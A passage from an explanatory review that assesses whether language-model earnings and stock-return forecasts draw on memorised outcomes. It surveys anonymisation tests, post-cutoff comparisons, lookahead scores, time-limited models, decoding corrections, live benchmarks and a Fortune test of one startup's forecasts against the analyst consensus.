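| GPT-5.6-Luna | 88% and 74% | 87% and 64% | 79% and 72% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 87% and 76% | 87% and 64% | 79% and 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85% and 76% | 85% and 69% | 81% and 73% |

GPT-5.6-Sol improved by about 16 points relative to the control while its recall fell sharply, and the size of its errors relative to the control barely changed. Forecast errors roughly doubled for every model in the later period, and repeating last year's figure also did much worse, so the later quarters were harder to forecast in general.

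In the earlier period, GPT-5.6-Sol could recall 87% of the results to within the margin, but when given the accounts and told to forecast, it got within that margin only 60% of the time. If it had copied its memory into its forecasts, it would have come close to 87%. Adding the sentence "Do whatever it takes to give the most accurate answer" raised accuracy from 60% to 65% in the earlier period and from 32% to 37% in the later one. Because the gains were about the same, the extra accuracy did not come from memory.

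That is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that memory played no part. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over the control in getting close to the EPS figure shrank from 16 points to 8, and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 15 to 3, as we would expect from a partial leak. Sol's change could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Luna's is nominally significant (p = 0.04), but it is the only one of eight such comparisons to reach that level, and eight independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

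The control also makes the direction results look better than they are. On GPT-5.6-Sol's quarters, the control's accuracy fell from 11 points above that of always predicting an increase to 8 points below, for reasons the test does not identify. Any model that avoided such a drop would seem to improve by comparison. Relative to always predicting an increase, all four models got worse, with GPT-5.6-Sol's lead falling from 11 points to 8 and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 9 to 2. With 50 companies, changes of this size may be due to chance, but they are not evidence that the forecasts improved.

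The dates are also a problem, because Li and colleagues grouped the quarters by when the company published its results, but the forecast date is the day before the quarter began. For a quarter that began on 1 April 2026, with results in July, GPT-5.6-Sol's June boundary falls after the forecast date, so the model may have information about April and May that a real forecaster on 31 March could not have had. A clean comparison needs quarters that began after the boundary, and most companies had not yet published results for one when Li and colleagues ran the test in October 2026.

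Another FinCutBench task did show the drop in performance expected if models rely on memory. The models ranked 30 US shares and funds by expected return over the coming month, with names and past returns in the prompt. After the boundary, all four did worse relative to the control, and the average fall was significant (p = 0.005). Performance on Chinese shares did not fall significantly. Three of the four models had only three months of later data, so the US result could also reflect an unusual summer. Still, the earnings result is not enough to conclude that memory is harmless in other forecasting tasks.

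### Telling the model what its score is for

Instead of asking a language model for a forecast, some researchers have it score a document for tone or risk and put the score into an ordinary statistical model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this keeps hindsight out of the results only when the language model's answer would be the same for someone who knew the future. Extracting a company's name from a filing meets that condition, but judging which of the company's risks matter does not, because someone who knew the future would know which ones came true.

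In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, whose knowledge ends on 1 October 2023, the latest earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2024. For each call, the model rated from −1 to 1 how much competitive pressure the company would face in the coming quarter. One version of the prompt gave no purpose for the rating. The other was identical except for one added sentence stating that the score would later help to predict earnings.

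Cao and colleagues ranked each company's score within its industry and year, then regressed next quarter's EPS on the rank from the neutral prompt and the change in rank caused by the extra sentence. More competition should mean lower earnings, so a useful score has a negative coefficient.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rank from the neutral prompt | −0.457 | −0.117 |
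| Change in rank from the added sentence | −0.188 | +0.056 (not significant) |

Before October 2023, the added sentence moved the scores in the direction that earnings later moved. After that, it added no predictive value. The input text and the model were the same, so the sentence can't have helped the model read the call better, or the benefit would have lasted. Cao and colleagues argue that naming the goal leads the model to rely on associations from its training data, some of which reflect results that came later. This can happen without the model recalling any particular figure.

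The evidence is suggestive, though weaker for earnings than for share returns, which were tested in the same way. The effect of the added sentence differed between the two periods, but the difference is borderline significant (p = 0.055, or 0.039 with more control variables) and rests on roughly seven quarters before the cutoff and five after. The neutral prompt's coefficient also shrank by three-quarters after the cutoff. This drop was not significant at the 5% level, but it may mean that the neutral scores contained some hindsight too.

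Their additional test of earnings forecast accuracy is hard to use. The goal-aware scores lost a reported 5.37 on a measure that cannot exceed 1, which suggests that a few companies with earnings near zero dominate the average.

The experiment also shows how tuning a prompt on past data can go wrong. A researcher who compared the two prompts on calls from 2022 and early 2023 would have chosen the one that mentions earnings, because its scores tracked later profits more closely. From October 2023 on, that choice would have brought no benefit.

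## Can tests tell forecasting from remembering?

Tests can show that memory contributed to a forecast, but they cannot rule it out. For earnings, the evidence suggests the effect is small. In the Chicago study, GPT-4 could not identify the companies, and it predicted the one year of results published after its training data ended about as well as earlier years. Researchers have run more of these tests on share prices, where some models did better when they could remember the outcome.

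### Hiding the company

Anonymisation removes the cues that could lead a model to a memorised result. To check that it worked, researchers ask the model to guess what they removed. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) ran this test on the text of company disclosures. Kim and colleagues ran it on 10,000 randomly chosen sets of accounts, requiring GPT-4 to give the ten most likely company names and the most likely year, even if it could only guess.

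GPT-4's ten guesses included the right company in 0.07% of cases. Ten names drawn at random from the sample's 15,401 companies would include it 0.065% of the time, so GPT-4 did no better than chance. It gave almost the same ten names every time, among them Tesla, Facebook and Amazon. It got the year right 2.95% of the time, compared with the 1.85% expected from picking one of the 54 years at random. But it nearly always answered 2019, 2020 or 2021, and the same answers given without looking at the accounts would have been right 3.3% of the time.

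Even so, a model may remember a company's results without being able to name the company. Kim and colleagues left the exact figures in the accounts, and annual reports print several years of figures side by side. Alder's report for this year shows sales of $440 million, and next year's report will show the new figure beside the 440. A model trained on that later report could learn to associate the two figures without linking either to Alder.

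A rough calculation suggests that this kind of recall explains little of GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 predicted a rise in 53% of cases, so predictions unrelated to the accounts would have been right about 50.3% of the time. If it remembered the result in a share r of cases and guessed in the rest, then

0.503 + r × (1 − 0.503) = 0.603, so r = 0.20

For memory to explain its accuracy, GPT-4 would have had to remember one result in five for thousands of companies, going back to 1968, while recognising almost none of the companies. Shah and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B could recall 1995 revenue for only 6% of companies, even when the question included the company's name. The simple prompt in the Chicago study contained the same figures as the longer one, yet GPT-4 was right only 52% of the time with it. If the figures alone triggered memories, GPT-4 should have been more accurate with the simple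 prompt too.

The longer prompt had GPT-4 write a full analysis before answering, which might still have led it to recall more. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the guessing test with that prompt on 500 cases, and the guesses were again very poor.

A more direct test would multiply every figure in a set of accounts by the same number. With a factor of 1.07, Alder's sales of 400 and 440 become 428 and 470.8, and its operating profits of 48 and 44 become 51.4 and 47.1. The margins are still 12% and 10%, so a model that analyses the accounts should make the same prediction, while a model that relies on recognising the original figures could no longer do so.

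In *Caution Ahead*, Levy (2026) is more sceptical about models' success on accounting tasks in general and, based on a series of experiments, attributes much of their superior performance to modelling artefacts rather than economically grounded mechanisms.

Text is harder to anonymise than accounts. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models read news with the company names masked and picked the right company from four candidates in 62–74% of cases, against 28% for a guess made without reading. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (2026) also found that a model could recognise companies from masked calls. It tested predictions of whether a company would later have to correct its accounts, and those based on the company's name alone scored nearly as well as those based on the full transcript. A model that recognises a company could also remember what happened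 to it, but recognition alone doesn't show that it does.

Masking also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately use. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found this loss can do more harm than look-ahead bias, especially when researchers remove numbers as well as names.

### What the name adds

If a forecast depends on memory, hiding the company's name should make it worse. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, one of their largest models, by replacing company names, share tickers and dates in the filings with placeholders. The model scored each filing for its likely effect on the share price. They then measured the rank correlation between scores and returns, which is 1 if companies rank in the same order on both and 0 if the two are unrelated.

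| | With names | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the first trading day after the filing became public | 0.0756 | 0.0717 |
| Return on the following day | 0.0391 | 0.0278 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model did not depend on explicit identifiers. The first row supports this, but in the second row the correlation fell by more than a quarter. The masked filings also kept all their other text and figures, and the model may have recognised some companies from these. The test covered only returns, so it doesn't show whether masking would change the model's EPS forecasts.

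*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) found a larger effect. AI agents decided whether to buy or bet against 56 large US stocks shortly before 598 earnings announcements in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Each agent decided once with the company's name shown and once with the name and dates hidden and the prices rescaled. The study measured share-price reactions, not earnings.

Including the company's name helped a multi-step reasoning agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only for announcements before its knowledge cutoff. With the name, the agent earned 0.30 percentage points more per announcement before the cutoff and 0.22 points less after it. A name could also help by indicating the type of business, but that benefit should have lasted beyond the cutoff.

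Results from the other models weaken this evidence. Including the company's name changed the return by at most 0.07 points for the three others that covered every announcement. A simpler Gemini agent did better with the name both before and after the cutoff. Each model also ran only once.

### Forecasting results that came after the training data

The cleanest way to rule out memory is to have the model forecast results published after its training data ended. Kim and colleagues used 2022 accounts to predict 2023 earnings, which companies reported in early 2024. GPT-4 was right 58.96% of the time and the neural network 59.10%.

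Kim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 with a stated cutoff of April 2023, but OpenAI later moved GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff to December 2023. By then, most companies had reported earnings for three of the year's four quarters. Kim and colleagues therefore reran the test on a version with a confirmed April cutoff and got similar results.

One year is enough to show that memory was not the main source of GPT-4's accuracy, because if it had been, accuracy would have fallen towards 50%. But one year can't rule out a smaller contribution from memory. Accuracy ranged from 50.25% to 60.81% over the last ten years of the main sample, so if 2023 was an easy year to predict, GPT-4's 58.96% that year could still be two or three points lower than it would have been with help from memory.

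The neural network learned only from the five years before each forecast, so comparing GPT-4 with it adjusts for easy and hard years. In the draft's yearly table, GPT-4 led the network by an average of 0.66 points in the ten years to 2021 but trailed it by 0.14 points in 2023. Losing a small benefit from memory would produce this pattern, but so could chance. If the two methods disagreed about one company in four, chance would typically shift the gap between them by about 0.7 points in a year with 5,000 companies. The yearly table also conflicts with the draft's overall figures, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 was ahead in the earlier years.

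Tests after the cutoff usually have little data. Wang's trading study had only 75 announcements that came after every model's cutoff. To reach statistical significance, a model would have to predict the direction of more than 62.7% of them correctly, compared with 54.2% for all 598. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so researchers must wait again for new results.

A fall in accuracy after the training cutoff does not prove that a model was remembering earlier results. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research agents on several tasks, including forecasting financial figures that companies had not yet disclosed. It compared forecast dates before June 2024, which the models' training data covered, with dates after July 2025. The agents scored higher on the earlier dates in 25 of 27 comparisons, including all nine for company figures. For US companies, the gap on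 those figures was 0.10 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for Chinese companies it was 0.35–0.45. Most agents scored between 0.4 and 0.8 on this task after the cutoff, so the gaps for Chinese companies are very large.

The *FinForesight* comparison suggests that the models had memorised some results, but it lacks a control model that could not have known them. In FinCutBench, even the old control model did much worse on later quarters, so some of the gap may come from later questions being harder.

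### Asking the model what it remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured memory separately for each forecast. They gave the model a company's name, its ticker and a date, with no news or accounts, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They then read off the probability of each answer before the model picked one and added up the first two:

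lookahead score = P(up) + P(down)

Suppose the model gives "up" a probability of 55% for Alder, "down" 15% and "unknown" 30%. The lookahead score is the sum of the first two, 0.70. The question contains no information about that day, so the probability the model gives to "up" or "down" instead of "unknown" must come from its training. Gao and colleagues give the example of Kodak, whose shares soared on 29 July 2020, the day after news of a large US government loan. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%.

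The score then enters a regression that tests how well the model's actual forecasts, made from news or earnings calls, predict the outcome:

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × score + β₃ × (score × forecast) + error

Here β₁ measures how well the forecast predicts the outcome when the lookahead score is zero, and β₃ measures how much better it predicts as the score rises to 1. If the forecasts came only from analysing the input, they should not be more accurate where the model remembers the outcome, so a positive β₃ is a sign of memory. However, a β₃ of zero does not show that a forecast is free of memory.

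Gao and colleagues ran the test on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023, using share returns and capital spending as outcomes, not earnings. When the model read news headlines, a forecast one step more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. Raising the lookahead score by one standard deviation increased that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. For capital spending two quarters after an earnings call, the same rise in the score strengthened the forecast's effect by about 12%. After the cutoff, the score's added effect, β₃, was no longer significant for either outcome.

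That last finding is weaker evidence than it seems. After the cutoff, the lookahead score is close to zero for almost every company, so there is little variation for estimating β₃. The sample also has only 7,568 headlines from after the cutoff, compared with 91,357 from before, according to the slides *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026). Before the cutoff, the score is probably highest for companies with heavy press coverage, and a model may forecast better for those companies for reasons other than remembering.

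The score can also miss memories, because a model that answers "unknown" gets a low score even if it remembers the answer. FinCutBench found that GPT-6-Astra could often pick the right answer to questions it had declined. A discussant's slides, *Discussion* (2026), note that Llama's forecasts could still predict outcomes after the cutoff, so memory was not their only source of accuracy.

Wang asked a similar question in the trading study, giving GPT-5.6 Luna only the ticker and dates. The model correctly predicted the direction of the share-price reaction for 59.2% of the 461 announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of the 137 after it, a drop that could easily be chance (p is about 0.2). A clearer sign of remembering is that the model chose not to trade on any of the 137 later announcements. Over the whole period, it was right 57.9% of the time with only the ticker and dates, while no agent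 that read news and other data exceeded 54.5%.

### Models that know nothing after a date

Researchers can train a model only on text written before the forecast date instead of testing it for memory. They usually build a series of models, one for each yearly cutoff. In the ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT series, each model is the previous one trained further on the new year's text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series in which each year's model is trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens. NoLBERT is also trained on time-limited text.

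The *DatedGPT* researchers checked their cutoffs by measuring how surprising each model found text from different years. For the 2020 model, the surprise rose steadily for text written after 2020, as it should if the model had not seen that text. They then measured look-ahead bias by forecasting share returns twice, once with the model available at the time and once with the latest model:

return = β₁ × forecast without later text + β₂ × (forecast with later text − forecast without it) + error

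A positive β₂ means that reading later text improved the forecast. Both models have the same design, so the improvement can't come from a difference in size. *DatedGPT* found a significant effect on returns. The Chrono researchers found a much smaller effect when they compared their models with a much larger conventional model. They concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting, according to Roy and colleagues.

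Time-limited models are less capable than the largest conventional models, which learn from trillions of tokens. Far less text exists from before, say, 2010. *DatedGPT* reports that ChronoGPT performs weakly overall. If a small time-limited model forecasts earnings badly, the cause may be its low ability rather than its lack of hindsight.

*Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (Brini, 2026) reports the test closest to earnings forecasting. Brini trained small models on earnings calls, with training cutoffs from 2010 to 2024, to turn each call into a list of numbers for a statistical forecast. The target was the change in next quarter's EPS from a year earlier, divided by the share price, for S&P 500 companies. Replacing the model available at the time with the 2024 model improved the forecasts a little, but on calls that none of the models had read, the gain was not distinguishable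 from zero. The replacement did not improve forecasts of share returns.

Brini's result suggests that little hindsight leaks through this kind of model, but the text of the earnings calls did not improve the forecasts. A forecast from numbers alone had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the outcome, and adding the text lowered it slightly to 0.241. A chatbot that reads an earnings call and forecasts EPS from general knowledge has more ways to use what it remembers.

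A language model whose training data ends before the test period can still receive later information from the software around it. Many systems use a second model to search documents and pass relevant passages to the first. Brini found that a search model trained on later text could find better passages, which improved the answers of a language model with the correct cutoff.

### Correcting the answer as the model writes it

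Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models still recalled past values under such instructions. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, instead adjust the large model's scores for each possible next token, using two small models. One small model has learned the material to be forgotten, and the other has learned only material that the large model may keep:

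corrected score = large model's score + α × (score from "keep" model − score from "forget" model)

The setting α controls how strong the correction is. Suppose α is 1 and the large model's next word for Alder will be either "increase" or "decrease".

| | Increase | Decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's score | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| "Keep" model's score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Forget" model's score | 1.5 | 0.0 |
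| Corrected score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability before correction | 73% | 27% |
| Probability after correction | 38% | 62% |

The "forget" model gives "increase" a high probability and the "keep" model doesn't, which suggests that the high probability comes from later information. The correction therefore lowers the probability of "increase". It has no effect when the two small models give the same probabilities.

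Merchant and Levy tested this correction on Google's Gemma 3, using one large model with 27 billion parameters and two small ones with 4 billion each. The correction greatly reduced the large model's recall of memorised company mergers and barely lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. It also changed which airline shares the model picked. Running the two small models adds about 30% to the computation, far less than training a large model from scratch would take.

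They did not test the correction on earnings forecasts, where it might work less well. The "forget" model must have memorized the same facts as the large one, and a small model may not have learned the EPS of thousands of companies. The method is also sensitive to the format of the answer. If one small model tends to produce a different layout from the other, the difference between their scores reflects the layout and not the facts. The method also needs the large model's scores for every token, so outsiders can't easily apply it to the strongest commercial models.

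### Filtering out familiar text

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, often by measuring how well the model predicts it. Finance researchers hoped to use it to discard forecasts that look memorised. Roy and colleagues built such a filter for trading signals and reported a large improvement. They withdrew that claim after an audit found that they had charged trading costs to the comparison strategies but not to their own. They had also treated test days about three weeks apart as consecutive, which made annual performance look about 4.5 times as good.

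More fundamentally, the audit also found that Roy and colleagues had used the same dates to label forecasts and to score them. They counted a forecast as memorised if its date fell before the model's cutoff, and one input to their score was the time between the two dates. The score therefore perfectly separated the forecasts labelled memorised from the rest without detecting any memory.

To remove this circularity, Roy and colleagues tested, one date at a time, whether the familiarity measures could pick out the models whose training data included that date. The measures at first reached an AUC of up to 0.99, where 0.5 is random guessing. But some models score all text as more predictable than others do, whatever they have memorised. After the researchers adjusted for this, the AUC fell to 0.487–0.537, close to chance. Dropping the weakest of their seven models improved trading results more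 than any filter did. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for much larger ones, which memorise more.

### Which tests have covered earnings

| Test | On earnings | On other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding names and dates | Kim and colleagues, direction of annual EPS | Wang and colleagues and Wang, share prices |
| Results after the cutoff | Kim and colleagues, one year; Li and colleagues, quarterly EPS | Wang, share prices |
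| Questions about memory alone | Li and colleagues, quarterly EPS | Gao and colleagues, returns and capital spending; Wang, share prices |
| Time-limited models | Brini, change in quarterly EPS | *DatedGPT*, share returns |
| Correction while answering | none known | Merchant and Levy, mergers and share picks |
| Membership inference | none known | Roy and colleagues, share returns |

Results for share prices don't apply directly to earnings. Price reactions to news are close to unpredictable, so a model that predicts 59% of them correctly with no input has probably remembered some. Earnings are partly predictable from accounts and guidance, so a model could reach the same score without remembering any, which makes memory harder to detect. Filings and articles also repeat a company's earnings for years, while few texts record how its shares moved on a particular day. Models may therefore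 remember earnings better than returns, so a small memory effect in a share-price test is only weak evidence that the effect is small in an earnings test.

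## How do the forecasts do when the result is not yet public?

Few live tests of AI earnings forecasts have been published, and their results are mixed. In a ten-week test that began in October 2025, the best AI research agent forecast about a quarter of company figures to within a few per cent. In a test by the magazine *Fortune* a year later, a commercial system came closer than the analyst consensus for 40 companies out of 50. But companies' results usually exceed the consensus, so a forecaster who always guessed slightly above it might have come closer about as often.

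### What a live test rules out

In a backtest, the outcome can leak in through the model's training data or its input. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls these parametric and feature leakage. A live test avoids both because the result has not been published when the model makes its forecast, so the tester doesn't need to mask names, estimate a knowledge cutoff or run an older model as a control. Most of Wang and colleagues' historical point forecasts, by contrast, were for results that were public before the models' training ended.

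A live forecast can still draw on a lot of late information. Suppose Alder reports its third-quarter results on 30 October. A forecast made on 29 October can use the managers' guidance from July, news from the whole quarter and the results of competitors that have already reported. Using this information is legitimate, but it makes the task easier than the one in FinCutBench, where the models had to forecast from the day before the quarter began. It may also give the model an advantage over the consensus, which can include analysts' forecasts that are weeks old.

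Live tests also tend to be small. Companies report once a quarter, so a test that covers one earnings season has only one result per company, and all the results come from the same economic conditions. Whoever chooses the companies can also make the test easier or harder without meaning to.

Failed tests may also stay private, which inflates results in the same way as reporting only the best of many prompts. If 20 firms with no forecasting skill each ran a trial on ten companies, with an even chance of beating the consensus on each company, there would be about a two-thirds chance that at least one firm beat it on eight or more.

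### Ten weeks of company figures

*FinDeepForecast* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest live test and has run since 27 October 2025. Its software generates new questions every Thursday, and the AI systems must answer them by the end of the following Sunday. The published scores cover ten weeks and 1,394 questions about eight economies and companies from nine share indices, including the S&P 500 and Japan's Nikkei 225.

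Of these questions, 723 ask for a figure that a company is about to publish, such as its revenue, EPS or return on assets. Another 247 ask whether an event will happen at a company, such as a merger or a change of chief executive. The rest are about the wider economy.

A numerical forecast counts as correct if its relative error is below a set tolerance:

|forecast − actual| / |actual| < tolerance

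The tolerance is 5% for amounts in the millions and 1% for percentages and ratios. For Alder's result of 2.01, any forecast between 1.91 and 2.11 would be within 5%, including the consensus of 2.05. Only forecasts between 1.99 and 2.03 would be within 1%. EPS is neither an amount in the millions nor a typical ratio, so it is unclear which tolerance applied.

Li, Yao and colleagues tested 13 systems, consisting of three deep-research agents and five language models, running each model both with and without web search. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best overall score, 39.5 out of 100, and Perplexity's agent scored 39.4. The overall scores combine two very different kinds of question.

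| System | Company figures right | Company events right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 26.7% | 80.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 26.2% | 81.4% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 23.5% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 23.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 with search | 22.8% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 20.7% | 79.8% |
| Grok 4 with search | 15.1% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with search | 13.4% | 76.9% |
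| Grok 4 without search | 11.5% | 73.7% |
| The other four without search | 6.8–8.5% | 61.9–73.3% |

Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that precise numerical forecasting is much harder than predicting events. That is probably true, but the two columns are not directly comparable. The event questions have yes-or-no answers, so always giving the more common answer would be right at least 50% of the time, whereas a random guess at a company's revenue will almost never be within 5% of the actual figure.

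The overall scores also depend on the mix of questions. Numerical questions made up 73% of the total, and accuracy rose over the ten weeks as the reporting season ended and these questions became rarer. The mix may also explain why 12 of the 13 systems scored highest on Germany, although Li, Yao and colleagues write that most did best in markets with plentiful information, such as the US and China.

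It is hard to judge whether 26.7% is a good score for company figures, because none of the 13 systems was a simple rule such as repeating the last published value. That rule would often be within 5% for some of the benchmark's 121 measures, such as goodwill and total assets, which change slowly. Profit is far more volatile. If the software drew the measures evenly, only about a dozen of the 723 company questions would be about EPS, so the benchmark provides little evidence about earnings in particular.

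Web search raised GPT-5's score on company figures from 6.8% to 22.8%. The prompts contained only the question and the deadline, so a model without search had to forecast next quarter's figure without seeing this quarter's. The low score without search reflects missing information as much as poor analysis. All the systems date from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

Some results could have been public before the agents made their forecasts. The software selected companies with results due "within the prediction window". If that window opened on the Thursday, a company could have reported on the Friday and an agent could have found the figure on the Saturday. The low scores suggest that this rarely happened, if at all.

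### How much a backtest flatters the same models

In FinForesight, Liu and colleagues gave the same models the same kind of task in a backtest and a live test. In both, the models forecast figures for US companies over one-week windows that began after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In the backtest, the companies had already published the figures, so an agent could find them online.

Liu and colleagues ran the backtest with three levels of protection. The first was ordinary web search. The second added a date control that rejected pages published after the forecast date. The third added another language model to read the remaining pages and discard any that contained later information. The score for each forecast is 1 minus its relative error, with errors above 200% counted as 200%.

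| Model | Backtest, open search | With date control | With date control and filter | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.853 | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.864 | 0.829 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.988 | 0.922 | 0.883 | 0.856 |

With open search, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average error in the backtest was about 1%, which suggests that it mostly read the published results. In the live test, the error was about 14%. The date control removed half of this gap. The rest may come from older pages updated after the forecast date.

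Liu and colleagues conclude that a backtest with both protections closely approximates live performance. The scores support this for these three models, with remaining gaps of 0.014 to 0.034. Performance still looked better in the backtest in all three cases, and in six similar comparisons on share returns and market reactions. Either some leakage survived the filter or the live week was harder to predict. The nine comparisons share the same few weeks and models, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

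They also take the live scores as evidence that the models can forecast, but a high score on this scale does not require much skill. In one of their examples, a system forecasting the fourth-quarter revenue of Vanke, a Chinese property company, repeated the second-quarter figure to the last digit and scored 0.93, higher than any live average in the table. That is only one case, but it shows why the live scores need a "no change" forecast for comparison.

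### Fifty companies against the consensus

Neither benchmark compared its systems with analysts. *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test by *Fortune* that did. In October 2026 the startup Samaya told Roberts, an editor at the magazine, that it could forecast results more accurately than analysts. Samaya and *Fortune* chose 50 companies, from ten sectors, that would report between 26 October and 5 November. For each company, Samaya forecast either EPS or revenue, whichever mattered more, and delivered the forecast at least a day before the results. *Fortune* compared the forecasts with the analyst consensus from Bloomberg, a financial data company.

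Samaya was closer for 40 of the 50. Roberts gives the forecast, the consensus and the result for five of them. Revenue is in billions of dollars and EPS in dollars.

| Company | Measure | Samaya | Consensus | Reported | Samaya's error | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Revenue | 34.52 | 34.77 | 34.31 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| UPS | Adjusted EPS | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.67 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
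| Palantir | Revenue | 2.30 | 2.18 | 2.31 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Permian Resources | EPS | 0.69 | 0.625 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.065 |
| Yum Brands | EPS | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

These are mostly notable wins and losses, so their average would not represent all 50. The consensus for Palantir was 5.6% too low, while Samaya's forecast was within 0.5% of the result. On Yum Brands, which Roberts calls Samaya's most notable miss, Samaya's error was 9% of the result, twice the consensus error.

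If Samaya had no skill and each comparison were a fair coin toss, the chance of winning at least 40 would be

P(40 or more) = [C(50, 40) + C(50, 41) + … + C(50, 50)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000012

or about 1 in 84,000. Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k companies out of 50.

This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which they are not. All 50 companies reported in the same two weeks. If the economy was stronger that quarter than analysts had assumed, most companies would have beaten the consensus together, and a forecaster whose estimates were generally above the consensus would have won most of the 50 comparisons because of one correct judgement. Even a modest correlation weakens the result considerably. If, for illustration, the correlation between any two comparisons was 0.1, the variance of the win rate would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, and the 50 companies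 would provide about as much information as eight or nine independent ones. The chance of winning 80% of the comparisons by luck would then be about 4%.

Samaya also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Roberts reports that its clients include banks and hedge funds. On its website, Samaya offers investment teams AI agents that search filings, call transcripts and licensed financial data, and describes work on improving earnings forecasts through post-training, which is further training after a model's initial training on a large body of text. Maithra Raghu, the chief executive, told Roberts that the system had learned mainly from public material such as filings, news reports and interview transcripts, and little from the private research that banks write for their clients. These details do not explain how the system turns documents into a figure.

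Raghu explained the losses by saying that analysts did better on very large companies, which are the subject of much private research. Amazon and Google, where Samaya lost on revenue, fit that explanation. But both companies' revenue fell short of the consensus, so the losses could also be explained by a tendency to forecast above it.

### The missing comparison

Most companies beat the consensus. According to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026), 84% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported third-quarter results by 13 November beat it on EPS, compared with a five-year average of 78%. The second-quarter figure, calculated after nearly every company had reported, was 87% according to *Earnings Insight* (2026), a regular report from the financial data company FactSet. Revenue beats were less common, at 77% for the same quarter.

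Part of the reason is that companies encourage analysts to forecast low, as Roberts (2026) explains in *Why companies' earnings always seem to 'beat' consensus estimates*. Analysts also prefer to stay close to each other's forecasts. The head of research at Zacks, a firm that compiles consensus estimates, told Roberts that there is "safety in numbers" and that analysts often adjust a strong view towards what others predict. Roberts suggests that an AI model does better because it isn't under this pressure. If so, much of its advantage comes from correcting a known bias, which simple arithmetic can also do.

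Suppose a forecaster adds a small margin m to every consensus. The new forecast is closer to the result than the consensus whenever

reported EPS > consensus + m/2

Alder's consensus is 2.05, so with a margin of one cent, the rule wins whenever EPS is 2.06 or more. Because the margin is so small, the rule wins almost every time a company beats the consensus. At the 84% beat rate, it would win about 42 of 50 EPS comparisons, two more than Samaya.

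The *Fortune* test also included revenue forecasts, which lowers that number. When about a quarter of the S&P 500 had reported, 83% of those companies had beaten the consensus on EPS and 66% on revenue, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026). If half of the 50 forecasts were for revenue, and 66% to 77% of companies beat the revenue consensus, the rule would win about 38 to 40 comparisons. This estimate is rough because the 50 companies may differ from the S&P 500, and Bloomberg's consensus may differ from FactSet's. Still, 40 wins is close to what a forecaster with no knowledge of individual companies could expect.

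A count of wins ignores their size, and adding one cent barely reduces the error. A more demanding version of the rule adds the typical beat:

forecast = consensus × (1 + typical surprise)

According to EconoTimes, total S&P 500 earnings were running 2.1% above estimates on 23 October, three days before the first of the 50 companies reported. Anyone could have added 2.1% to the consensus for the three EPS forecasts that Roberts lists.

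| Company | Consensus plus 2.1% | Reported | Error of the rule | Samaya's error | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPS | 1.654 | 1.67 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Permian Resources | 0.638 | 0.69 | 0.052 | 0.00 | 0.065 |
| Yum Brands | 1.521 | 1.56 | 0.039 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The rule was closer than the consensus in all three cases and closer than Samaya in two. But we can't tell which method is better from three companies picked for a news story, and Yum Brands was Samaya's worst case. Samaya's forecast for Permian Resources was exactly right and far better than the rule's. For Verizon, Samaya correctly forecast a result below the consensus, which a rule that always adds to the consensus can never do. Cases like Verizon are the best evidence of skill, so the number of times Samaya correctly went below the consensus would be more informative than the total of 40.

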